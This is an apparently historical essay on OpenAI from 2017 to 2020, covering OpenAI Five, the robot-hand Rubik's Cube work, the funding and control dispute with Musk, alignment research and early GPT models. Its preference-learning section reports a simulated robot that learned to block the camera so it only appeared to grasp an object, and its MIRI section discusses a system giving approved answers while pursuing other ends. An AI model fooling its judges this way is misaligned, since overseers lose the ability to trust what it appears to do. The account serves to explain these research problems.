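| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
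| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 |

The two August losses to paiN Gaming and Chinese Legends came at The International, a year after the one-on-one win, and both games lasted over 45 minutes. The program at the time favoured large early fights. If they went well, it could win in under 20 minutes, but if the opponents avoided them, the program fell behind and could not recover. In the last days before the event, OpenAI's team repeatedly changed the size of the training steps, hoping for a sudden improvement, a habit they later called "designing skyscrapers".

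Three days after the second loss, OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM, which raised the number of weights from 44 million to 157 million. The program won all 12 later games in the table. By then it had also trained for months longer and received more information about the game, so the wins weren't due only to the larger network.

OG were the reigning world champions, and no AI system had beaten the champions of an esport before. OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days, and it won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%). Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes as soon as they saw their heroes. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once. The program was clearly much harder to exploit than the one-on-one bot, although its opponents were limited to the same pool of 17 heroes.

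### What the extra compute achieved

By the time of the OG match, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² operations. That was about 2,900 times as many as the transformer's English-to-German training run and about two fifths of the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. The figure counts only the chips that updated the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Playing the practice games took another 80,000 to 170,000 processor cores. Sutskever had told Musk in June 2017 that the five-player game would need experiments at least ten times larger than the one-on-one version, and the number of processor cores ended up increasing about a hundredfold.

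*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) puts OpenAI Five's total experience at 40,000 years of Dota, compared with a little over one year for a person who has played for 10,000 hours.

The most encouraging result for the 2017 thesis was that the Dota program learned to plan over long games through more experience, without a fundamentally new method. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that researchers, including its own, had generally expected games this long to require one. The program used PPO, which was then less than a year old but followed a familiar approach, and LSTMs, which dated from the 1990s. Training gave later rewards less weight, and for much of the run a reward three minutes away counted for about 37% of its full value. When Berner and colleagues extended this three-minute horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes for an already skilled program,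 it played even better.

Adding machines kept helping, as Brockman said, but the measured effect was smaller than his testimony suggests. With eight times as many machines, the program reached a given early level of skill about 2.5 times sooner, so each doubling sped up training by about 36%. The faster run used about three times as much compute to reach that level. The benefit seemed to grow at higher levels of skill, and Berner and colleagues did not adjust the other settings to suit each number of machines.

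Design also made a large difference. During the ten-month run, OpenAI changed the network or the game over twenty times without starting again. It then trained a new network from scratch with the final design, using 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the compute used in the original run. The new network won over 98% of its games against the old one. Better settings and inputs had reduced the compute needed by at least a factor of five, but the researchers had needed ten months of large experiments to find them.

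The program learned best when it used each piece of experience about once. Using the same data two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the program from learning to play competently at all. Data only a few minutes out of date also slowed training considerably. Berner and colleagues concluded that, early in training, the quality of data mattered even more than the amount of compute. This is consistent with the role Amodei gave data quality in his memo, but not with a theory that hardware accounts for nearly everything.

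### Training a robot hand in simulation

OpenAI's robotics team trained a network in a physics simulator and then transferred it to a five-fingered robot hand, because a real hand breaks and can't practise for thousands of years. But no simulator gets friction, weight and the play in each joint exactly right, so a network may learn tricks that work only in the simulator.

The team therefore randomised the simulation. If gravity, friction and the size of the object vary between practice sessions, the network has to learn movements that work in all of them, and the real world may fall within the range it has practised. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) applied this method to turning a block in the hand. The researchers chose the ranges themselves and spent months adjusting them.

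For the cube, Akkaya and colleagues automated that choice. Training began with a single simulation based on measurements of the real hand. The program regularly set one property to the edge of its range and tested the network, then widened the range if the network did well and narrowed it if the network did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real figure is 9.8) and the cube's weight from 36 to 158 grams. The training used PPO and the same software as the Dota project, and amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

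The team also tested the new method on the block. The score is the average number of turns the hand completed in a row, up to 50.

| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest and largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two networks were almost equally good in simulation, but the one trained with automatic ranges did five times better on the real hand. The comparison also shows that such skills break easily. The original block-turning network averaged 18.8 turns in 2018, but 4.0 when the team ran it again in 2019 after changing the hardware and the simulation.

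The cube network had an LSTM, whose memory let it adjust to the particular hand and cube it was handling. In simulated trials, the first attempt at turning the whole cube over took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the times jumped and then fell again. They could also predict from the memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Adapting to new situations was one of the gaps Sutskever had listed in July 2017. The network adapted only in a modest sense, since the cubes differed only in ways that training had covered. The real hand also managed some moves while wearing a rubber glove or with its fingers tied together, but the team did not measure how often.

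### How often the hand succeeded

Each trial started with a solved cube, which the hand had to scramble by following a fixed sequence. Scrambling takes the same movements as solving, and it meant people didn't have to set up a scrambled cube correctly every time. The full sequence had 43 steps: 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. Akkaya and colleagues ran ten trials for each network.

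| Training | How the system tracked the faces | Completed half the sequence | Completed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months (best network) | Sensors in the cube | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
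| Same best network | Cameras | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The best network had a success rate of 60% for a Rubik's Cube that needs 15 quarter-turns and 20% for one that needs 26, the most any cube can need. With only ten trials, 2 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A hand that completes each step 96.3% of the time will get through 43 in a row only about 20% of the time, so the low rate for the full sequence doesn't mean that the hand was clumsy at every step. Useful work in a kitchen or a factory also consists of long sequences, so each step has to be far more reliable than that.

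A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, worked out how to solve the cube, and the network carried out the moves. In the best trials, a modified cube transmitted the angles of its faces by Bluetooth. Cameras tracked the cube's position, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips.

OpenAI announced that it had trained neural networks to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand. Within days, Marcus objected that the announcement was misleading because most non-experts would not realise that a symbolic algorithm had done the solving. He also complained that it gave too little prominence to the sensors and the low success rate. Akkaya and colleagues had disclosed all of this in their paper, explaining that existing software easily finds the moves and that the hard part was sensing and control. They were right, and the real achievement was dexterity. But "solving" a Rubik's Cube normally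 means working out the moves, so Marcus's complaint about the headline was fair. His point also matters for the 2017 thesis, because the complete system combined neural networks with a symbolic algorithm.

### One method, no general agent

PPO worked on both Dota and the robot hand, two problems with little in common, and the two teams shared training software. This supports the idea that one learning method can serve many purposes. But each network could do only the task it was trained on. OpenAI Five could not play another video game, and nothing it had learned about planning helped the robot hand.

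The program coped fairly well with variety within Dota. Early in training, it learned only about 20% more slowly with a pool of 80 heroes than with 17. But those heroes all shared the same map, rules and goal, and the network still had to practise with each of them. This fell short of OpenAI's 2016 goal of a single agent for many games. In June 2017 OpenAI also had a separate project on learning new games quickly, about which Sutskever told Musk "we're not where we want to be". Berner and colleagues ended with a narrower hope, that their methods would work for any contest between two teams that computers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies, a description that fits few jobs.

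### The end of the robotics team

OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research in October 2020, a few months after it released the language model GPT-3. The decision became public in July 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, mentioned it on a podcast. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, he said that progress was enormous wherever data was plentiful, and that a shortage of data had held robotics back. OpenAI gave a second reason in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021), saying that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback (in which people's judgements supply the reward), led to faster progress.

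Zaremba's explanation resembles Amodei's. When people cited robotics as evidence against scaling, Amodei replied that robots only lacked data. Simulation was supposed to provide that data, and it provided 13,000 years of it, but only for the cube. Someone has to build another simulator for the next object. Text already covers an enormous range of subjects without anyone having to simulate them. On the same podcast, Zaremba said the team had once expected to go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning, but he now thought pre-training was a much cheaper way to make a model more intelligent.

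He said he still believed "quite strongly" in the team's approach to robotics, according to The Robot Report. When OpenAI returned to robotics in 2024, it started from pre-trained models instead. Wodecki (2024) reported in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* that the company was hiring engineers to train language models that also handle other kinds of input, such as images, for use in its partners' robots.

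## What the belief changed at OpenAI, 2017 to 2019

OpenAI's leaders came to think that donations could not pay for the computers they would need. In a post about Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) dates this to early 2017, when the founders began calculating how much compute AGI might require and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. In their messages from 2017, they mentioned much smaller sums for the near future.

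### The cost of the hardware

In July 2017, Sutskever asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He estimated that the equipment would cost at most $12 million, or about $2,700 for each extra GPU, and that running it for a year would cost another $5–6 million. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he thought the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion.

A charity could afford the first step. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the 2026 trial, and a year of those payments would have covered it. Brockman met Musk the day after Sutskever's email. He reported to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, that Musk had told them to "do what we need to do" about GPUs.

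Sutskever also hoped to get ahead of Google by securing exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up that was designing an unusually large AI processor. At the meeting with Musk, Brockman brought up a "reverse merger" with Cerebras. As a charity, OpenAI had no shares to offer Cerebras's owners, so a merger would probably have required a new legal structure. The conversation also turned to OpenAI's structure more generally. In messages to Zilis that OpenAI later published, Brockman wrote that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but might not be right now, and that he and Sutskever agreed.

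The merger never happened, but OpenAI still considered becoming a company. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it was another reason to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should stay a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and turn into a government project at some later date.

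### The fight over control

After the Dota win in August, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever negotiated terms for about six weeks. According to notes of a September call, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said that they had to move from a non-profit to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" in the form of a "B-corp or C-corp or something". A C-corp is an ordinary company. By a B-corp they meant a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. Sutskever preferred a new entity bound to OpenAI's mission.

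They could not agree on who would run it. Zilis told Brockman that Musk seemed unwilling to budge on owning 50–60% of the shares, and Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had at first suggested 90%. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected his influence to fall to 25% as the board grew to sixteen people. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

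Five days later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They feared that the proposed terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", when OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was his main motivation. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough, discussions were over, and he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit.

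The 2017 thesis made this quarrel more bitter. If enough hardware would lead to AGI within years, whoever controlled the company that owned the hardware might control the AGI too. If the founders had expected AGI to require decades of scientific discovery, they would have had less reason to fight over board seats.

### Donations, coins and Tesla

Brockman and Sutskever still wanted a company. In private notes dated 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed no more than $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not make the laboratory move faster at that point. The eventual target was $10 billion. Musk said he had supplied 70% of the cash so far, and he predicted that donors who saw the larger figure would "run to the hills". OpenAI's record with donors supports his prediction. It had announced $1 billion at its launch, but the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk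 and just over $90 million from everyone else.

In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion by selling a new digital currency to the public. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed at first. On 31 January he rejected the plan because it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and he wrote that the laboratory was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that potential backers had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He added that OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit, because the moral high ground was its biggest tool.

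The money was to pay for custom chips, a massive data centre and a software team. Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had a "credible path" on software, which was self-play among many competing agents. He thought Dota and AlphaGo had validated it. The largest gains came from text prediction instead, but the mistake set OpenAI back less than it might have, because a data centre built for self-play can also train language models.

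Musk then proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, whose car business could pay for the research. The others refused, and he announced his departure at a staff meeting in February 2018. Joshua Achiam, a researcher who was there, testified that he objected to Musk's plan to race towards AGI at Tesla because it seemed unsafe, and that Musk called him a jackass. Amodei later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy, with an inscription urging him never to stop being a jackass for safety.

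### Capped profit and Microsoft's investment

By December 2018 OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, and Altman was arranging to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. Musk thought even several hundred million dollars would be far too little. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote, and he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant without a dramatic change.

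In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the non-profit's board that could sell stakes to investors and give shares to employees. It capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the non-profit. Few companies have ever returned that much. But Brockman had told Congress nine months earlier that AGI might create as much value as 100 Microsofts, and on that assumption the cap would leave most of the value to the non-profit.

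Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft and other backers would not donate such sums and wanted a financial return. Backers could invest without accepting the 2017 thesis. According to Daily Sabah, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI had said its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing. He said most people at Microsoft were "very skeptical". Microsoft was also looking for a way to compete with Google.

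The cap on investors' profits lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI restructured into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit still controls the company, and in January 2026 OpenAI valued the non-profit's stake at about $130 billion.

### Personal gain and the 2026 trial

Musk sued in 2024, and his lawyers argued instead that Altman and Brockman had taken over a charity to enrich themselves, and that compute was partly a pretext. Their best-known exhibit was Brockman's private journal, where he wrote in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyers also pointed out that Brockman owned shares in Cerebras, which by then had a deal with OpenAI. Brockman replied that he had never hidden those shares from Musk and had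 taken no part in decisions about the deal.

Brockman's journal also raised doubts about his honesty. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the non-profit. Two months later Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A judge cited both statements when she sent the case to trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). OpenAI replied that Brockman was explaining why he should refuse Musk's demand for a commitment, and that he never made one. The longer extracts OpenAI published fit this reading, but they also contain the line "the true answer is that we want him out".

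A passage in "Honest Thoughts" is better evidence of motive than the journal, though it received less attention. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not objected earlier to his control. They volunteered this at the time, against their own interest, and OpenAI published it.

OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had wanted a for-profit company with himself in charge, and had sued only after starting a competitor, xAI, in 2023. They said he had attached no conditions to his donations. Musk testified that he had never opposed a company that served the non-profit. He said he did not regard Microsoft's 2019 investment as a breach and believed the looting came later.

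The documents contain evidence that OpenAI needed capital and that its founders hoped for personal wealth, and the two are compatible. Brockman and Sutskever believed OpenAI needed a large computer before anyone offered them shares, and donors had provided nowhere near $10 billion. Musk's lawyer suggested in court that OpenAI could have raised the money through donations, as universities do, since Stanford collects billions in a year. But Stanford has a century of rich alumni, and Musk himself had told the founders in 2017 that nobody would donate so much. Still, a shortage of computers explains only why OpenAI needed investors, not how much of the company its founders should own.

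On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding as her own (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not settle the merits of the case. Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. A trial lawyer told Axios (*In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*) that the case had not answered its central question of how freely a non-profit may restructure after making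 commitments to donors and the public.

### Safety research on existing networks

The thesis also affected how OpenAI studied alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its operators intend. If AGI will be a larger version of a present-day network, researchers can start experimenting on such networks now, instead of only reasoning in general terms about a system that might work in some unknown way.

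Christiano made this case in a November 2016 essay. By "prosaic AGI" he meant a system that reaches human level without revealing any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence. He thought nobody would know how to align such a system and that building it would not necessarily teach anyone how, so waiting was a poor plan. Prosaic AGI might also arrive sooner than a system that depended on undiscovered ideas, leaving less time to prepare.

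The argument for starting early does not require the strict form of the thesis to be true. Under the broad form, researchers still have to find some learning methods, but they end up with a trained network whose objective somebody has to choose. Work on choosing that objective would probably still be useful.

### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike of DeepMind and three colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Reinforcement learning requires somebody to write the reward as a formula, and the paper addresses the many tasks for which nobody knows how. For example, a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to define one in terms of joint angles.

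The team replaced the formula with a second network, the reward model, which learned from people's choices. While the agent practised, the program showed a person two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and the person picked the better one. The reward model gave every moment of a clip a score. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the model's prediction was

chance that the person prefers clip 1 = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

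If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the model predicts about a 73% chance that the person will choose clip 1. If the person chooses clip 2, gradient descent lowers R₁ and raises R₂. Meanwhile, the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn a high score from the reward model. To save the person's time, the team trained several reward models and asked mostly about pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed.

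A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. On a set of standard simulated-robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons per game had mixed results on seven Atari games. In the driving game Enduro, agents exploring at random seldom overtake another car, so they earn few rewards. People gave credit for getting close, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained with the same learning method on the game's real score. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

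The method also trains the agent to please the judge, a weakness that more compute does not remove. In one of the team's experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A better camera angle would fix this case, but the problem is greater when judges cannot evaluate a system's work, as OpenAI expected would happen with AGI. OpenAI later used preference learning to train language models to follow instructions.

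### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a remedy in May 2018 in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers in short turns, and a person decides which gave more true and useful information. In one example, a traveller asks where to go on holiday, and one system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller then only has to judge the last point in dispute instead of researching every destination.

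Debate could save a great deal of work because it follows only one line of argument. If every claim allows ten possible objections, six rounds give a million possible lines. Irving and colleagues compared debate with results from the theory of computation. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only check short arguments directly can decide a much larger class of problems, called PSPACE, which includes working out who wins certain complicated games. The comparison relies on an assumption about people, that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

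"AI Safety via Debate" describes an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained to guess a digit from a few bright pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time.

| Pixels the judge saw | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

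The improvement is large, but the conditions favoured honesty. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not lie about its brightness. The debaters were search programs, not trained networks, and no human judged the results. The experiment shows that competition can help a weak judge in a simple setting, but it provides little evidence about whether people can judge arguments between systems that know much more than they do.

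### The contrary view at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, had studied the dangers of advanced AI long before OpenAI existed. It took seriously the possibility that such an AI would be a learning system. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight areas of research on how to specify the right objective and how to avoid harm when the objective does not quite match the designer's intentions. But MIRI did little further work on this agenda, because most of its researchers did not find the problems tractable at the time. They expected that aligning an AGI would require deep new insights into intelligence, even if building one did not.

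Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued with Christiano in 2018 about a related proposal called amplification. In amplification, a person and several copies of a weak AI assistant divide a hard question into easier parts. Researchers then train a new assistant to reproduce the group's answers, and repeat the process with copies of the new one. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky doubted that many not-so-bright agents could add up to a powerful understanding unless they were in effect running the code of an AGI that none of them understood. He also thought the plan would fail at the start, because the first assistant would have to be very capable, and gradient descent on human-labelled examples could produce a system that gave approved answers while working towards different ends.

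Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific pressures during training and does not appear "magically". He wanted to build weak agents without those pressures, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat. His reply shifts the disagreement to whether anyone can check that a network is free of such pressures, which nobody in 2018 could do by looking inside a large network.

The experiments with backflips and digits could not settle the disagreement between OpenAI and MIRI, because Yudkowsky's warnings concerned systems much more capable than their judges. MIRI's position was hard to turn into a research programme while the insights it needed were missing. OpenAI's approach at least let researchers find failures such as the deceptive grasp and try to correct them. It also gave OpenAI a reason to regard building more capable systems as part of safety work, which critics could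 fairly see as convenient.

### The public case in 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter of principles it would follow on the way to AGI. The Charter said that OpenAI's primary duty was to humanity and that it expected to need "substantial resources". OpenAI also promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival qualified. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affected society, which gave it a reason to compete.

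A month later Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute*, which estimated that the compute used in the largest known training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000 times. AlexNet was at the beginning of this period and AlphaGo Zero near the end. Doubling every 18 months, in line with a common version of Moore's law, would have produced only a 12-fold increase.

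OpenAI later shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 3.4 months and changed the comparison to a two-year doubling, which gives a 7-fold increase. In 2019 it added older systems and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012.

The trend did not last. At 3.4 months per doubling, the compute used in the largest training run should have grown more than 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues examined over 100 systems and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. That is growth of 4 times a year, compared with 11 times in OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI's general point still held, because compute kept growing far faster than it had before 2012.

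Simple arithmetic could have cast doubt on the higher figure in 2018. Suppose the largest training run that year cost $10 million and computing per dollar doubled every two years. To increase compute 11-fold a year, a laboratory would have to spend nearly 8 times as much each year, and a run in 2023 would cost about $250 billion.

On 26 June Brockman presented the analysis to Congress. He argued that AGI might come sooner than people commonly expected because its three foundations (algorithms, data and compute) were all improving. New systems could learn from unlabelled books or generate their own data in simulation, and OpenAI was tracking over 45 start-ups building AI chips. He said networks still had only about as many artificial neurons as an insect has real ones, so there was plenty of room to grow, although he acknowledged that the two numbers are not directly comparable. He told the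 subcommittees that data and compute were "rapidly becoming less significant bottlenecks", which may have been true of the field, although OpenAI itself was looking for billions of dollars to buy compute.

Brockman said he did not know whether growing compute and near-term improvements in algorithms would be enough for AGI, and he thought it unwise to be too confident in either direction. He asked Congress to fund better measurement of AI progress and to lay foundations for international coordination. His testimony therefore supports neither form of the thesis outright, though it treats the strict form as a serious possibility. He was less guarded in the abstract of a conference talk he gave that year. The abstract, published by O'Reilly, attributes OpenAI's results to "simple ideas coupled with large amounts of computation".

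Sutskever went further in November at the AI Frontiers Conference. He said OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility", according to Synced's *OpenAI Founder*. His evidence was that deep learning had repeatedly overcome barriers people thought insurmountable. Besides ImageNet, Go and Dota, he cited realistic generated images and English-to-French translation, where the best score had risen from 37 to 45 in four years. He also pointed to the growth in compute.

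These examples show that known methods kept improving on tasks with clear scores. Sutskever acknowledged that unsupervised learning, reasoning and abstraction remained difficult, and he offered no guarantee. He was making a claim about risk as much as a forecast. A fair chance of AGI soon is reason to prepare for misuse and badly specified goals, even if that chance is below half.

### Hiring, publishing and the universities

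The laboratory planned to grow much faster once its leaders expected large investments.

| Date | Staff planned in July 2017 | Staff planned in January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 120 | 100 |
| End of 2019 | 200 | 300 |
| End of 2020 | no figure | 900 |

OpenAI had about 100 employees when it announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, which matches the later plan. Brockman had told Musk that when OpenAI lost people, it was almost always over pay. A company could offer them shares, which a charity could not, so the new structure helped OpenAI recruit as well as pay for hardware.

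OpenAI also gave less importance to academic papers. "We don't encourage paper writing," Brockman wrote in January 2018, and he did not want the laboratory judged by how many papers conferences accepted. In the Charter, OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse. It still published its work on PPO, preference learning, Dota and the robot hand in detail during these years.

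OpenAI had begun to move away from openness before it adopted the new view of compute. Early in 2016, when Sutskever still considered computing clusters less important than ideas, he told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from the results, he wrote, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered, "Yup". In 2017, the founders came to believe they were closer to building AI than they had thought.

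Sutskever's argument about large experiments implied that universities would fall behind companies. A 2020 study by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, *The De-democratization of AI*, supports him. They examined about 170,000 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that after 2012 large technology companies and elite universities gained ground in AI research and crowded out less prestigious universities. They attributed this to unequal access to compute, but talent and data were also moving to the companies, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from hardware. A university group could still have trained the large transformer of 2017, but not OpenAI Five.

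## Language models from 2017 to GPT-3

Judged by compute, text prediction began as a side project at OpenAI. GPT-1, its language model of June 2018, took 0.96 petaflop/s-days to train, while the Dota program took about 800 times as much. GPT-3, its language model of May 2020, used nearly five times as much compute as the Dota program, and GPT-3's results became the main test of the 2017 thesis.

### One unit that tracked sentiment

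*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, April 2017) described a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. The network was a variant of the LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units and roughly 80 million weights. Training was a single pass through 82 million reviews, about 38 billion characters, and took a month on four GPUs.

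To test whether the network had learned anything useful, the team then gave it sentences from film reviews, recorded the values of its units, and trained a simple classifier to tell from those values whether each sentence was favourable. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time on a standard test, compared with the previous record of 90.2%, set by a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed 232 labelled sentences to match that record, while the earlier systems had used 6,920.

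The researchers found that the classifier relied almost entirely on one unit, whose value was higher for more favourable reviews. On longer film reviews, that unit alone gave the right answer 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together and 94.1% for the best specialised system. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, the tone of the reviews usually matched.

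To see why predicting characters might produce such a unit, it helps to know what training tries to reduce. The error of a language model, called its loss, is

loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability the network gave to the character or word that actually came next. Suppose, as an invented example, that a review has reached the words "I would". Satisfied customers always continue with "recommend" and dissatisfied ones with "not", and five customers in six are satisfied. A network that ignores the tone of the review can do no better than give the two words probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6, for an average loss of 0.45. A network that has kept track of the tone knows which word is coming, and its loss is zero. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that keep track of tone, although nobody has told the network that tone exists.

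Amodei extended this argument to harder cases in a 2023 conversation with Patel. To continue "two plus two equals", a network needs the answer. If Mary puts an object in a room and Chuck removes it while she is away, a network has to infer what Mary believes to predict what she does next. Understanding would therefore reduce the loss, but training won't necessarily produce it, because cruder tricks also reduce the loss and may be easier to learn. A network with few weights will presumably learn whatever helps prediction most often, which in product reviews includes tone.

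On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, 10,000 times as many labelled examples improved the 2017 network's accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and a simple classifier that counted words and phrases did slightly better. The network also did badly at comparing sentences that described pictures. Radford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect better from a network trained only on product reviews, and they suggested training on a wider mix of text. *Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025) re-examined one of the network's units and urged caution about reading a concept into a single unit.

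Sutskever was one of the three authors. Two months later he told Musk that self-play was a key path to AGI, and he did not mention this result in either of his released emails from that summer.

### GPT-1

In June 2018, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the sentiment network's LSTM with a 12-layer transformer. Instead of reviews, they trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. The model, GPT-1, had 117 million weights, not many more than the sentiment network. Training made about 100 passes through the 5 gigabytes of text.

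After this pre-training, the team fine-tuned the network by training it briefly on labelled examples of one task. They wrote every task as a line of text so that the network needed almost no changes. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the passage and the question to each possible answer in turn and had the network score each result.

| Task | Earlier best | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for a short story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
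| English exams for secondary-school pupils | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| Judging whether one statement follows from another (2,490 examples) | 61.7 | 56.0 |

GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 tasks. It averaged 74.7 on a group of these tasks, while the same network without pre-training averaged 59.9, so pre-training on novels improved performance on quite different tasks. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM reduced the average to 69.1. The LSTM had only one layer, and if it was too small, this comparison exaggerates the transformer's advantage.

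These gains came mostly from better methods, and OpenAI hadn't invented all of them. In 2015, two Google researchers had pre-trained an LSTM on text and then fine-tuned it, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement. GPT-1 trained for a month on a single machine with eight GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had hundreds. Radford's two most important models each took a month to train, although Sutskever had told Musk that breakthroughs consistently came from models that take 7 to 10 days.

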